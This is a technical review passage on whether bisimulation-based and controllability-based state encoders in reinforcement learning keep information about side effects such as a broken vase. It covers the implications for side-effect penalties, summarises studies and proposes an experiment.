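Because of discounting, a trained encoder may miss a difference in reward 500 steps away, as the earlier calculation showed. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) shows how to do without the discount, using a game to define the distance between two states. The first player chooses one of the states and an action to take there, trying to expose a difference in reward. The second player responds with an action in the other state and chooses how to pair up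 the possible next states, trying to keep the rewards alike. In the version that corresponds to the ordinary metric, the second player must use the same action. The distance is the total difference in reward that the first player can force. It is well defined even with $\gamma = 1$, when a unit of reward 500 steps away counts as much as one now.

The total can be infinite, as when one state leads to a unit of reward at every step forever and the other leads to none. No encoder can place two codes infinitely far apart, so this metric is harder to use as a training target. It also fails to separate states that differ only in a vase that never affects reward, because the second player can copy each action and pair next states with the same $x$, so the first player never finds a difference.

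Side effects that change reward only slightly can disappear even when the change is immediate. Suppose the robot arrives at the goal for a reward of 1 if the vase is intact and 0.99 if it is broken. In the vase room, states that differ only in the vase's condition are then at most 0.01 apart. (This and the distances below leave out the factor $1-c$, as Castro does.) An encoder with a tolerance of 0.01 can merge them. Zhang and colleagues limit how much such merging can change the value of a state, and here the change is tiny. But the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.5 to zero. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent has lost, however little reward is at stake in each, so a limit on the change in value does not limit the error in the penalty. The robot now compares 0.891 for going through the vase with 0.729 for going around, and breaks it.

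### Changes that matter only under some policies

All five metric-learning methods that Luo and colleagues tested use on-policy distances, which can merge states that differ only under actions the policy never takes. For the robot that always uses a screwdriver, they can merge the state where the drill is broken with the state where it works. A penalty computed from codes that merge these states misses the broken drill, but a penalty computed from exact codes for the ordinary metric can detect it.

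The programs do not follow the on-policy definition strictly because, as Luo and colleagues point out, they take their rewards from a memory of past steps, many of which come from earlier policies. If the robot used the drill early in training, a trace of the drill's condition may remain in the code.

The on-policy version of the proof also requires that the policy not depend on $u$, since otherwise the two states can lead to different actions. Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy may depend on $u$. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 on the next step. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the two actions have the same value, so an optimal policy could take the first when the vase is intact and the second when it is broken. Both states then have the same value, but the rewards arrive at different times, so the on-policy distance is $0.9 + 0.9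 \times 1 = 1.8$.

A more natural case is a careful robot whose policy is to go around an intact vase but to walk straight across the cell if the vase is already broken. Counting from the start, the reward arrives on the fourth step if the vase is intact and on the second if it is broken. The on-policy distance between the two starting states is $0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629$, so the code does distinguish them.

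Even so, the code can represent the vase while the robot is choosing a route and stop representing it once it breaks. Suppose the robot slips and ends up standing among the pieces, one step from the goal. Under its policy, it will earn a reward of 1 on the next step, just as it would from the last cell of the detour with the vase intact. The on-policy distance between these two situations is zero, so they share a code, and a detector that reads the code cannot distinguish a robot that broke the vase from one that walked around it.

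A policy that reads only the encoder's output can't respond to anything the encoder leaves out. If the encoder merges the intact and broken starting states, the policy acts the same way in both, and the on-policy metric then provides no signal to separate them again. Even if the encoder kept them separate, training on the task reward alone would teach the robot to walk through the vase, unless something outside the encoding kept it careful, such as a penalty computed from another view of the room.

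MICo, an on-policy distance, carries no information about whether the vase is broken if the policy ignores the vase, although it seems to escape the proof. Luo and colleagues note that MICo can put states that differ only in noise at a positive distance, because it averages over independently drawn next states. But when the policy ignores the vase, the distance between "intact" and "broken" equals the distance between "intact" and itself, so the positive value comes only from randomness in $x$.

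### Why a detector may need to ignore things

A detector that used the raw image could register the broken vase, but it would also register every other change. Suppose a camera image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A television fills 6,000 of them, and each changes by an average of 0.1 between frames, for a total of 600. Breaking the vase changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, for a total of 50. A penalty that adds up these changes is about 600 at every step and about 650 when the vase breaks. The broken vase is easy to miss if the television's total varies by more than 50, which is quite possible with cuts and fast movement.

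In the vase room, such false alarms can even cause the damage. Suppose the television adds 0.3 to the penalty at every step until the robot arrives. The detour takes longer, so the robot pays more of these charges:

$$\text{through: } 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.3\,(1+0.9) = -0.17,$$

$$\text{around: } 0.729 - 0.3\,(1+0.9+0.81+0.729) \approx -0.30.$$

The robot breaks the vase even though the detector penalizes the break by the full 0.5. It will do so whenever the background penalty exceeds about 0.21 per step. An encoder that removed the television but kept the vase would restore the scores to 0.4 for breaking the vase and 0.729 for going around it, so the robot would go around. The false alarms also give the robot a reason to switch off the television, much as a poorly chosen baseline led the agent in the sushi restaurant to take away a diner's food.

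A detector can avoid some false alarms if its baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Luo and colleagues model a background video as a frame number that goes up by one at each step, whatever the agent does. With this model, the real image and the baseline image show the same frame, so the detector doesn't count the video as a change. This requires knowing what would have been on the screen. A learned model can't predict a live broadcast in detail, and random camera noise will differ between the real image and the predicted one.

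Attainable utility preservation compares returns rather than pixels, but it has a similar problem if it estimates those returns from distracting images. Because it takes absolute differences, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the estimates for acting and for doing nothing have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action with no effect receives an average penalty of about 0.11 for each auxiliary reward. An encoder that removes the distractions can make the estimates more accurate and reduce this penalty.

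Some trivial changes would not cancel out even in a perfect simulation, because the agent does cause them. Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic environments, in which a small action such as moving about can eventually change the weather. An agent that could predict this would face a large penalty for almost anything it did. It might then do nothing, or the designer might lower $\lambda$ so far that the agent could also cause serious damage. One response is to describe the world less finely. For example, a system that forecasts demand for an online shop should work with totals rather than model each customer. Lindner and colleagues caution that a coarser description can still include the weather, so a detector also needs a way to tell an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

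Leaving out variables that the agent cannot influence is safer. Their distribution is the same with or without the agent, so omitting them cannot hide a side effect in those variables. However, it can make a side effect elsewhere harder to attribute. For example, the robot cannot influence the wind, but either could break a vase. If the wind breaks it, a detector that registers the broken vase but has no information about the wind may attribute the damage to the robot.

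## Do trained encoders really discard these changes?

The proof that breaking a vase doesn't change the code assumes an encoder that reproduces the bisimulation metric exactly. Trained networks only approximate the metric, so they may discard less or more information than the theory predicts. Most papers on these methods report returns, which don't measure what the codes contain. Luo and colleagues also measured the codes themselves for seven methods.

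### A score for ignoring noise

Their measure, the denoising factor, compares distances between codes. It starts from an observation that the agent meets, called the anchor. A positive example shows the same task-relevant state with different noise, such as the robot in the same pose in front of another video frame. A negative example is any other observation drawn at random from the agent's experience. With Pos for the average distance between the codes of anchors and their positive examples, and Neg for the same average with negative examples,

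$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}.$$

The factor lies between −1 and 1. If a new video frame moves the code a third as far as a random new observation does, the factor is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. If the new frame doesn't move the code at all, the factor is 1.

A high factor doesn't show what else the encoder has dropped. A code that recorded only one of the robot's knee angles would also score 1, because Pos would be zero and Neg would not. All the noise in the study is exogenous, so an encoder could get a perfect score whether or not it kept information about a broken vase.

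### Seven methods in 370 configurations

Two of the seven methods don't learn a distance. Soft actor-critic trains its encoder only through its estimates of future return. DeepMDP adds a loss for predicting the reward and a self-prediction loss for predicting the next code from the current code and action.

The other five learn a distance: DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP. DBC-normed is Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's version of DBC, which caps the length of the codes. Luo and colleagues left out its extra reward and its action predictor. MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", replaces the Wasserstein distance with the distance between sampled next states. SimSR gives all codes the same length, compares them by the angle between them, and samples the next codes from a learned model. RAP corrects the reward difference for the randomness of the policy's actions.

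In 20 tasks, the agent received physical measurements, such as joint angles, mixed with random numbers. In 14 tasks, it received camera images in which 93% to nearly 100% of the pixels were background. The background was either plain or filled with photographs, videos or random pixels. Combining the tasks with the different types and strengths of noise gave 370 configurations.

The table gives average returns on two of the measurement tasks, making a robot run and a hard version of turning an object with a finger. The agent also received 32 strong random numbers, redrawn at every step. "Normalised" means Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each code to a standard average and spread.

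| Method | Run | Run, normalised | Turn | Turn, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 635 | 535 | 178 | 496 |
| DeepMDP | 348 | 776 | 168 | 926 |
| DBC | 24 | 343 | 98 | 96 |
| DBC-normed | 629 | 760 | 415 | 473 |
| MICo | 456 | 611 | 207 | 335 |
| RAP | 649 | 662 | 111 | 201 |
| SimSR | 761 | 762 | 885 | 917 |

Across all tasks, SimSR did best with measurements and RAP did best with images. DBC consistently did worst, although it had outperformed competing methods on video backgrounds when Zhang and colleagues introduced it. Soft actor-critic and DeepMDP were strong throughout, and DeepMDP with normalisation did about as well as SimSR on the six tasks chosen for closer study.

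Many earlier papers had used grey videos as distractors, but these were not much harder than a plain background for soft actor-critic and DeepMDP. A good return in front of a grey video is therefore weak evidence that a bisimulation loss removed the video. Random pixels were the hardest background.

RAP's metric also contributes little to its success with images. Its program computes the distance between two codes as the average of their squared lengths plus the angle between them, weighted by one millionth. The angle therefore barely affects the distance, and Luo and colleagues remark that this setting "almost disables metric learning".

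### What the metric adds

Most of these methods train one encoder with several losses at once, which makes it hard to tell which loss removes the noise. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder with only the loss under test. An ordinary soft actor-critic agent collected the data, and the second encoder did not influence the agent, so all methods learned from the same kind of experience.

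On the six selected tasks, a metric loss alone removed some noise, but less than a self-prediction loss alone. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help. MICo's denoising factor stayed fairly low, as its theory predicts, because MICo can assign a positive distance to two observations of the same state.

Self-prediction penalises codes for containing what the model can't predict, but a vase that stays broken is very easy to predict. If self-prediction mostly determines what these encoders keep in practice, the bisimulation proof may overstate how thoroughly they discard information about lasting damage. This is an inference, since the study didn't include any lasting damage.

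Luo and colleagues give several reasons why the metric loss works less well in practice than in theory. All five methods use rewards from old experience to approximate on-policy distances, which don't always ignore noise. Most also rely on an imperfect learned model of what happens next. The other losses can also push the encoder toward different representations.

Some codes can't represent the distances they should learn. SimSR's distance between two codes is at most 2, but the theoretical upper limit on the distance between two states in these tasks is 100, 200 or 400, depending on how often the agent repeats each action. Such an encoder has to distort any distance above 2, however long it trains.

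### Noise that lasts

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested whether it matters how long noise persists. Their paper is mainly about empowerment, an objective that trains agents to influence their surroundings, but an appendix examines DBC. The agent moves through a two-dimensional maze and observes its coordinates $x$ and $y$ and five random numbers. The researchers measured sensitivity by how much the code varied when one part of the observation changed.

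The codes varied much less with the random numbers than with the agent's position when the numbers were independent from one step to the next. They became significantly more sensitive to the noise when each number was correlated with its previous value. Bastankhah and colleagues trace this to DBC's world model. Correlated noise is partly predictable, so the model predicts different futures for two observations that differ only in noise, and the loss treats them as different situations. The model's predictions did vary with the noise, in a trend that closely matched that of the codes.

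A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two observations earn the same reward and differ only in a noise value, which makes their codes differ by $\delta$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the noise difference remains after one step, an accurate model predicts next codes that differ by $\rho\delta$. DBC's target for the current distance is then

$$\gamma\rho\,\delta.$$

For independent noise, $\rho$ is 0 and the target distance is zero, so training pulls the two codes together at once. For a permanent difference, $\rho$ is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is then $0.99\,\delta$, only 1% below the current distance, so the pull is a hundred times weaker than for independent noise.

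DBC's program may even reverse the pull. According to the formulas listed by Luo and colleagues, it counts a difference $\delta$ below 1 between current codes as $\tfrac12\delta^2$, but counts a difference between predicted codes in full. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the difference is permanent, the measured distance is 0.005 and the target is 0.099. Training would then push the codes further apart, so a small trace of the change would grow. Bastankhah and colleagues used this program, so the mismatch may have contributed to their result, though neither paper tests that explanation.

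Lasting damage is very strongly correlated over time. This suggests that an imperfect encoder may keep a trace of a broken vase by accident, although nothing in its training requires it to. There is similar evidence from models that learn by predicting their own next code. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) explain in *JEPA-Bisim* that these models give too much weight to "slow features", such as background textures and lighting, because slow features are easy to predict. One such model, which had learned to navigate a simple maze, failed when the background changed.

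But Toso and colleagues regard slow features as a defect and add a bisimulation loss to suppress them. A broken vase is also a slow feature, so the better such a method works, the less likely the accidental trace is to survive.

The photographed rooms in VIBES's robot-arm tests stay the same throughout an episode, so $\rho$ in the calculation above would be 1. Even so, the codes that Freed and colleagues examined had lost most of the information about the rooms. A designer therefore can't count on an encoder to preserve evidence of damage just because the damage persists.

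### A coordinate that the reward ignores

A second test by Bastankhah and colleagues involves something the agent controls, unlike the exogenous noise in the maze. They first rewarded the agent for approaching the point (10, 10), which made both coordinates matter. When they changed the reward to depend only on the distance from a target value of $x$, the codes became much less sensitive to $y$.

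The agent changes $y$ whenever it moves up or down, and the second reward does not depend on $y$. This makes $y$ the closest published analogue of the vase, and the encoder behaved much as the theory predicts. The result also weakens the hope that an encoder will retain the vase's state because it persists over time, since an agent's position also usually changes little from one step to the next.

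The comparison is limited because the agent can undo a change in $y$ by walking back, but it can't undo breaking a vase. If walls block the way to the target, $y$ also affects how soon the agent gets there, so even an ideal encoder would keep some information about it. An encoder can also retain information about $y$ while being barely sensitive to it. If $y$ shifts the code by only a thousandth of a unit, but nothing else shifts it in that direction, a second network could still recover $y$ precisely.

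### When rewards are rare

An encoder can also lose more than the theory intends. The on-policy metric puts all states at distance zero if the agent never finds a reward, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show how the distances shrink as rewards become rarer. In a deterministic world, for pairs of states drawn at random from those the policy visits over the long run,

$$\text{average distance} = \frac{c_R}{1-c_T} \times \text{average difference in reward}.$$

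With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$, the factor is 100. An agent that earns a reward of 1 in half the states it visits and nothing in the rest has an average reward difference of 0.5 and an average distance of 50. If it earns the reward in only one state in a thousand, the average distance is about 0.2. When the average distance is zero, the embedding has collapsed and every observation gets the same code.

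A collapsed code omits the vase, but it also omits the robot's own position and damage that will reduce reward later. Suppose a robot breaks the tool it needs before it has ever finished the task. Its encoder has no reward difference from which to learn that the tool matters, so a penalty computed from the codes at that moment would miss the break. This can happen early in training, when agents are also clumsiest.

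Dropping reward from the loss doesn't solve the problem. Toso and colleagues compare states only by where they lead, and note that an encoder can then minimise the bisimulation loss by giving every state the same code. They prevent this with another loss that keeps the codes spread out. That loss is designed to preserve variation in directions that slow features don't dominate, so it wouldn't necessarily keep a record of the vase.

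In experiments, sparse rewards sometimes made codes grow without limit instead of collapsing. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this failure, which they call explosion, when they trained DBC on a pole-balancing task that rewarded the agent only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. The world model can predict codes that lie further apart than any real ones. These predictions raise the target distances, which pushes the real codes apart and leads to predictions that lie even further apart. Capping the length of the codes made training stable, and in one run the average distance settled at the value the formula predicts. Without the cap, DBC made no progress on a sparse pole-swinging task with videos in the background.

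### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train an encoder for reward, let the agent cause lasting damage that the reward ignores, and check whether the codes reveal it. A literature search found no such experiment, but two papers from 2026 describe most of the technique.

*CausalDreamer* (2026) describes a model that divides its code into four groups, two for reward-relevant information and two for the rest. To test this division, the researchers rendered the same episodes twice, with identical physical states, actions and rewards but different backgrounds. On two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the code fell into the reward-irrelevant groups. The remaining 21% and 26% fell into the reward-relevant groups, which should not have changed.

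*FF-JEPA* (2026) applies a similar method to objects. It renders a scene again with only an object moved, then with only the robot's gripper moved by the same distance, such as 4 centimetres, and compares how far the code shifts in each case. A test for side effects would make the same comparison with the object broken instead of moved.

The denoising factor can be adapted in the same way. The room would contain a vase that the robot can break, and neither the vase nor its pieces would affect movement or reward. The experiment could run as follows:

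1. Train several encoders on the same task, with and without a bisimulation loss or an information bottleneck. The training data should contain plenty of intact and broken vases.
2. Record new episodes and render each one twice, with the same actions and the same background video. In one copy the vase breaks when the robot reaches it, and in the other it stays whole.
3. Measure the average distance between the two codes at matching moments after the break. Call it Brk.
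4. Put this distance in place of Pos:

$$\mathrm{DF}_{\text{break}} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Brk}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Brk}}.$$

A factor of 1 is a success for a background video, but for the vase it would mean that the encoder had given the intact and the broken vase the same representation. An encoder suited to detecting side effects would score close to 1 for the video and clearly lower for the vase.

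A vase is small, so the factor alone could be misleading. If Neg is 1 and Brk is 0.05, the factor is 0.90, even if the code records the break perfectly. The researchers should therefore also train a classifier to tell from a code whether the vase is broken, and test it on unseen episodes, where guessing would be right half the time. The robot takes the same route in both copies, so the classifier couldn't use the route to tell them apart.

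Two controls would help interpret a failure. Testing an untrained encoder would show how much information about the vase the architecture itself preserves. Training the encoder on a version of the task in which breaking the vase reduces reward would show whether it can register something that small.

A third variation would test the inference that encoders keep lasting differences by accident. The vase would mend itself after a few steps in some rooms and stay broken in others. If the inference is right, the classifier should do better in the rooms where the vase stays broken, even when it is given only codes from the first moments after the break.

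## Can a representation ignore the background and keep what the agent changes?

Training could aim for an encoder that keeps what the agent can influence, such as a vase it might break, and drops what it can't, such as a background video. Several methods have this aim, mostly to help agents learn and plan among distractions rather than to prevent damage. A side-effect penalty could use the resulting representations only if they record the vase, as well as damage that the agent causes rarely, after a delay or indirectly.

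### Giving each kind of information its own place

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the curtain and the bird, also offer a way to keep the bird. Their Denoised MDP divides a world model's latent code into parts that follow the rules given earlier for $x$, $y$ and $u$, and a decoder reconstructs the image from all the parts.

The fuller version has all three parts, with the bird in $u$. The simpler version has only $x$, which receives the agent's actions, and $y$, which evolves by itself. In the simpler version, the bird belongs in $x$ with the curtain, because a model without access to the actions can't predict when the bird will fly off. The policy receives only $x$ in both versions, so its code includes the bird only in the simpler one.

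The same scene can fit these rules in many ways. A model could even put everything into $x$, which would filter out nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore charge more for information in $x$ than for information elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_u\big).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward. Each KL term is the divergence used in RePo, computed for one part of the code. $\alpha$ sets the overall penalty on information, and $\beta$, which is at most 1, multiplies that penalty for everything outside $x$. In the experiments with a robot at a desk, $\beta$ was 0.125, so the objective penalized a bit in $x$ eight times as much as a bit in $y$.

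The main experiments used the two-part version, which keeps the bird, because it trained faster (23 hours against 26 on one task) and sometimes earned higher returns, not because of any concern about side effects. The three-part version may have done worse because its extra part makes the model harder to fit.

On three simulated-robot tasks with videos in the background, the two-part version had an average return of 598, compared with 228 for Dreamer and 188 for DBC. On plain backgrounds, Dreamer did slightly better, at 849 against 801. These scores can't show whether the code keeps side effects because, by the paper's classification, the scenes contain nothing that is both controllable and irrelevant to reward.

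### The blocks on the desk

Wang and colleagues modified RoboDesk, a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, by adding a large television that plays natural videos. A green button on the desk switches on a small light and tints the television picture green. The agent earns reward for moving the arm close to the button, pressing it and making the picture greener. The room lights flicker, the camera shakes and the button's sensor gives noisy readings. The desk also holds blocks, a handle and other movable objects, which the arm can disturb without affecting the agent's reward.

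In theory, the two-part version should put the blocks in $x$. But the paper reports that $x$ tracked changes only in the arm, the button, the light and the greenness of the picture, and that the model treated everything else as noise. If the arm pushed a block in those recordings, the model classified a side effect as background, but the arm may never have touched one. The researchers tested how well a network could recover the arm's joint positions from the codes, and the Denoised MDP did best. Running the same test on the blocks' positions would settle whether $x$ includes them.

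The difference in penalty per bit could lead training to treat a breakable object as background. Suppose a vase starts each episode in one of 64 places, and the robot breaks it once in 1,000 steps. Recording the place takes 6 bits. If the vase is in $x$, those bits add 6 units of penalty, and the break adds almost nothing because the model can predict it from the action. If the vase is in $y$, the 6 bits add only 0.75 units. The model can't predict the break there because $y$ doesn't receive the action, but this adds only about 11.4 bits over the whole episode, or 1.4 units. The total is about 2.2 units in $y$ against 6 in $x$, so training favours treating the vase as background. If the robot broke and remade the vase many times per episode, the unpredicted changes would add up and $x$ would have the lower penalty.

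This calculation ignores the roughly 4.3 bits per step that $x$ can carry without penalty, so it applies only once other information has used up those bits. It also assumes that the model can trade one term of the loss against another, whereas the theory assumes a perfect fit. Still, it suggests that a Denoised MDP is more likely to keep an object that the agent moves constantly than one that it breaks once.

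### Removing the reward from bisimulation

Bisimulation drops the vase because all its distances start from differences in reward, so an obvious remedy is to leave the reward out, as Toso and colleagues do in JEPA-Bisim. They want one world model to serve many planning tasks. A large pretrained network turns the image into a set of features, and a smaller encoder turns the features into a code $w$. For two situations with codes $w$ and $w'$ and actions $a$ and $a'$, the loss is

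$$\Big(\lVert w-w'\rVert_2 - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert_2\Big)^2,$$

where $T$ predicts the next code.

However, the exact metric behind this loss can't distinguish between any two states. Leaving out the reward term has the same effect as setting every reward to zero, so the on-policy distance between any two states is zero, as it is for an agent that has never found a reward.

The rest of the training determines what the code keeps. The loss for predicting the next code contributes, but a constant code satisfies it too. The loss that keeps the codes spread out is decisive. Toso and colleagues found that the pretrained features vary most along a direction that mainly reflects the background and layout, so this loss doesn't require the same spread in every direction.

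The representation could retain information about a broken vase in this way, but only if the break makes the features vary enough. A yes-or-no detail that is true in a fraction $p$ of the training images has a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a vase that is broken in half of the images, but only about 0.001 for one that is broken in one image per thousand. Recording such a rare break adds little to the variance of the features, so training does little to encourage it.

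A representation keeps common changes better than rare ones. In PushT, one of the test tasks, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. When the background changed, JEPA-Bisim planned more reliably than the model it extends, with codes up to ten times smaller. It could hardly have done this without information about the block, so a code learned without rewards can keep an object that moves in most of its training recordings.

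### Working out the action from its effects

An encoder can also learn what is controllable from the agent's own actions. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, introduced AC-State, which needs no reward. A network receives the codes of two observations that are $k$ steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them:

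$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(a_t \mid \phi(o_t),\, \phi(o_{t+k});\, k\big).$$

The program draws $k$ at random, up to a maximum $K$. In theory, AC-State picks the encoder that uses the fewest distinct codes, out of all the encoders that allow the best predictions. In practice, it adds an information bottleneck and rounds each code to one of a limited set. A television that the agent can't influence doesn't help to predict actions, and the model never has to predict an image, so the bottleneck removes the television from the representation.

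If a robot arm can manipulate an object on a table, Lamb and colleagues want the code to include that object, whether or not a task depends on it. A small example shows how the loss works. A robot stands in front of a vase and randomly moves forward, moves back or stays where it is. Moving forward breaks the vase. After one step, the robot's position already reveals which action it took, so the vase adds no information about the action.

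If the robot is back where it started after two steps, it may have stayed twice, moved back and then forward, or moved forward through the vase and then back. From its position alone, all three first actions are equally likely, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the vase is broken, the robot must have moved forward first, and if it is intact, only two possibilities remain. Recording whether the vase is broken therefore lowers the average uncertainty to 0.67 bits. Training the encoder to identify the first action favors keeping this information, even without a reward.

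The example also shows why AC-State looks more than one step ahead. Lamb and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. AC-State's codes matched the nine positions perfectly. A version that used only successive observations gave the same code to three different positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted. The codes only had to record the arm's position, so the test doesn't show whether they would also record that the arm had knocked something over.

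To ignore the background, AC-State needs data in which the robot's actions don't depend on it. If the robot responds to the television, the picture on the screen helps to predict its actions, so training encourages the encoder to keep the picture. Bastankhah and colleagues found that AC-State's codes retained noise even when the data-collecting policy depended on it only partly.

### Damage that the agent can't undo

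AC-State's guarantee doesn't cover irreversible changes such as a broken vase, because the proof assumes that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other in at most $D$ steps (the diameter). Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a robot that becomes permanently stuck or damaged. They also assume a finite number of states, which in practice rules out a robot that interacts with many objects.

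Irreversibility doesn't stop the loss from working, though. In the example above, the robot can't mend the vase, but the loss still separates "intact" from "broken". This only requires a starting point from which the robot can reach both.

The more serious problem is that the training data contain too few examples of irreversible changes. Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State to learn from one continuous run without resets, and their proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state. But a broken vase stays broken. If the vase breaks halfway through a run of 10,000 steps and $K$ is 10, only about one pair of observations in 1,800 has the break between them. With three possible actions, recording whether the vase is broken can save at most 1.58 bits in predicting the action for each of those pairs, or less than 0.001 bits averaged over all pairs. Recording it also adds 1 bit to each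 of the two codes in every pair, so the bottleneck will remove the vase from the representation unless the bottleneck is extremely weak.

Resets would help, because the average saving would be about a hundred times larger if the robot started in a new room every 100 steps and broke a vase in each one. Designers who want such a code to represent rare damage therefore have to let the agent cause that damage often during training, which is practical in a simulator but not in somebody's home.

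### Consequences that arrive late

The maximum gap $K$ limits how late a consequence can be. Lamb and colleagues argued that looking $D$ steps ahead was enough, but *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives a counterexample with four states. The agent has a choice only at state $a$, where one action takes it through $b$ and $c$ and back to $a$ in three steps, and the other takes it through $d$ and back to $a$ in two.

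The diameter is 3, because the agent needs three steps to get from $d$ to $c$. Within three steps of leaving the junction, the agent can be at $d$ after one step or three, but at $c$ only after two. These times don't overlap, so predicting the first action never requires telling $c$ from $d$, and AC-State merges them. After four steps the agent can be at either, depending on what it did, so the merged code loses information about something the agent controls.

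Levine and colleagues prove that looking $2D^2+D$ steps ahead is enough whenever any number of steps is. For the four-state example, this gives 21 steps instead of 3. Looking further ahead still fails when the world runs in a fixed cycle, so that the agent can be in some states only on even steps and in others only on odd ones, because no starting point leads to both kinds of state in the same number of steps. They fix this by adding a second loss for predicting the next code from the current code and the action. They prove that, with both changes, every encoder with the lowest possible loss records everything the agent controls in finite worlds with deterministic controllable dynamics.

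The repaired guarantee still assumes a finite diameter, so it doesn't cover irreversible damage. If a vase can't be mended, $D$ is infinite and the formula gives no usable value for $K$. A designer would have to guess how long consequences can take. Suppose a robot cracks a pipe, and the floor floods 200 steps later whatever the robot does in the meantime. With $K = 50$, no training pair contains both the blow to the pipe and the flood, so learning to predict actions doesn't train the encoder to record the flood. The encoder may still record the crack, if the camera shows it. If the robot could have prevented the flood by closing a valve near the end of the 200 steps, the flood would help predict whether it had closed the valve, and training would favor recording the flood.

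### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, train an encoder with a comparison familiar from side-effect penalties, between taking an action and doing nothing. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization, learns the ratio

$$\log \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ again stands for doing nothing. They give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Pressing the power switch changes the odds that the lamp is on, but the colour behaves as it would have anyway, so it cancels out of the ratio. Comparing many actions in this way should produce a code in which each number tracks one variable that the agent can control. Such a code would be very convenient for a side-effect detector, because the vase would have a number of its own.

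The researchers tested the method on three grid worlds that the agent observed as images. In the hardest, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. They measured how well each true variable could be predicted from its best-matching number in the code. The average score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The code failed to track one coordinate of the door's position, but a code for controllable variables should leave that coordinate out, because the agent can open and close the door but can't change its position.

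It is less clear that the comparison with doing nothing was responsible. The score was 0.51 without that comparison, a drop smaller than the variation between runs, but it fell to 0.20 without the loss that links each code to the next.

The theory also requires some action to have an immediate effect on each variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't control every relevant variable in one step. The ratio could therefore miss delayed effects, as in the earlier example of the robot that leaves the front door open when it goes shopping. Opening the door changes the door at once, so the ratio reflects that change. The wind knocks over the vase later, when the robot is out and none of its available actions can affect the vase, so the ratio at that moment contains no information about the vase.

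### Learning from how a state came about

An agent trained for empowerment, which rewards influence over its surroundings, learns a set of policies called skills. Its empowerment in a starting state $s_0$ is

$$\max_{p(g)} I(G;\, S^+ \mid s_0),$$

the largest amount of information that the future state $S^+$ can carry about which skill $G$ the agent used. The value is high when the agent has many skills with reliably different outcomes. During training, a second network tries to identify the skill from the starting state and the outcome.

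Bastankhah and colleagues show that this network learns two codes. The forward code represents the starting state and groups states that offer the same possibilities. The backward code represents the outcome and groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. The backward code is more useful for detecting side effects, because that requires working out what the agent has already done.

The backward code provably distinguishes any two states that differ in something relevant to control if the controllable part of the world is deterministic and, for any two of its states, there is a common starting point from which the agent can reach either in exactly $n$ steps. Unlike AC-State's assumption, the second condition doesn't require that the agent can return to earlier states, so the guarantee can cover irreversible damage. It covers late damage only if $n$ is large enough.

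Rare damage is also less of a problem, because training makes it more common. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in an optimal set of skills, every outcome the agent can reach has some chance of occurring. If the robot can break the vase, it will therefore practise breaking it. This supplies the data AC-State would lack, but also makes training dangerous anywhere except in a simulator.

The backward code can still omit damage that happens by chance. Bastankhah and colleagues describe a door that is locked or open at random. The agent reaches the locked door and the open door by the same actions, so the two states share a backward code even though the agent can do far more when the door is open. Similarly, suppose the only way into a room is a one-way corridor containing a vase, which is always intact at the start and breaks half the time as the robot squeezes past. Every skill that leads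 into the room carries the same risk of breaking the vase, so the vase's condition afterwards doesn't reveal which skill the robot used. The backward code therefore doesn't need to record that the robot broke the vase.

In experiments with a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera, the codes responded at least roughly 1,000 times more strongly to the agent's state than to added noise. In the maze, a linear formula recovered the agent's coordinates almost perfectly from the codes. As in the earlier maze test, the agent can undo these changes to its state, so the result is weak evidence about changes it can't undo, such as a broken vase.

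### Dividing the code of a newer world model

*CF-JEPA* divides the code itself, with 128 of its 192 numbers for controllable information and 64 for exogenous information. When the model predicts the next code, only the controllable part receives the action. One loss trains the controllable part so that the action between successive frames can be inferred from it, and another penalizes the exogenous part if a network can infer the action from that part. A further loss keeps the codes spread out. The planner uses only the controllable part.

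The table gives success rates on two tasks, with and without coloured rectangles moving along the edge of the image. CF-JEPA extends LeWM. Like CF-JEPA, SMWM learns to predict actions, but it doesn't divide its code.

| Task | Moving rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach target | none | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| Reach target | 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push block | none | 96% | 83% | 78% |
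| Push block | 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
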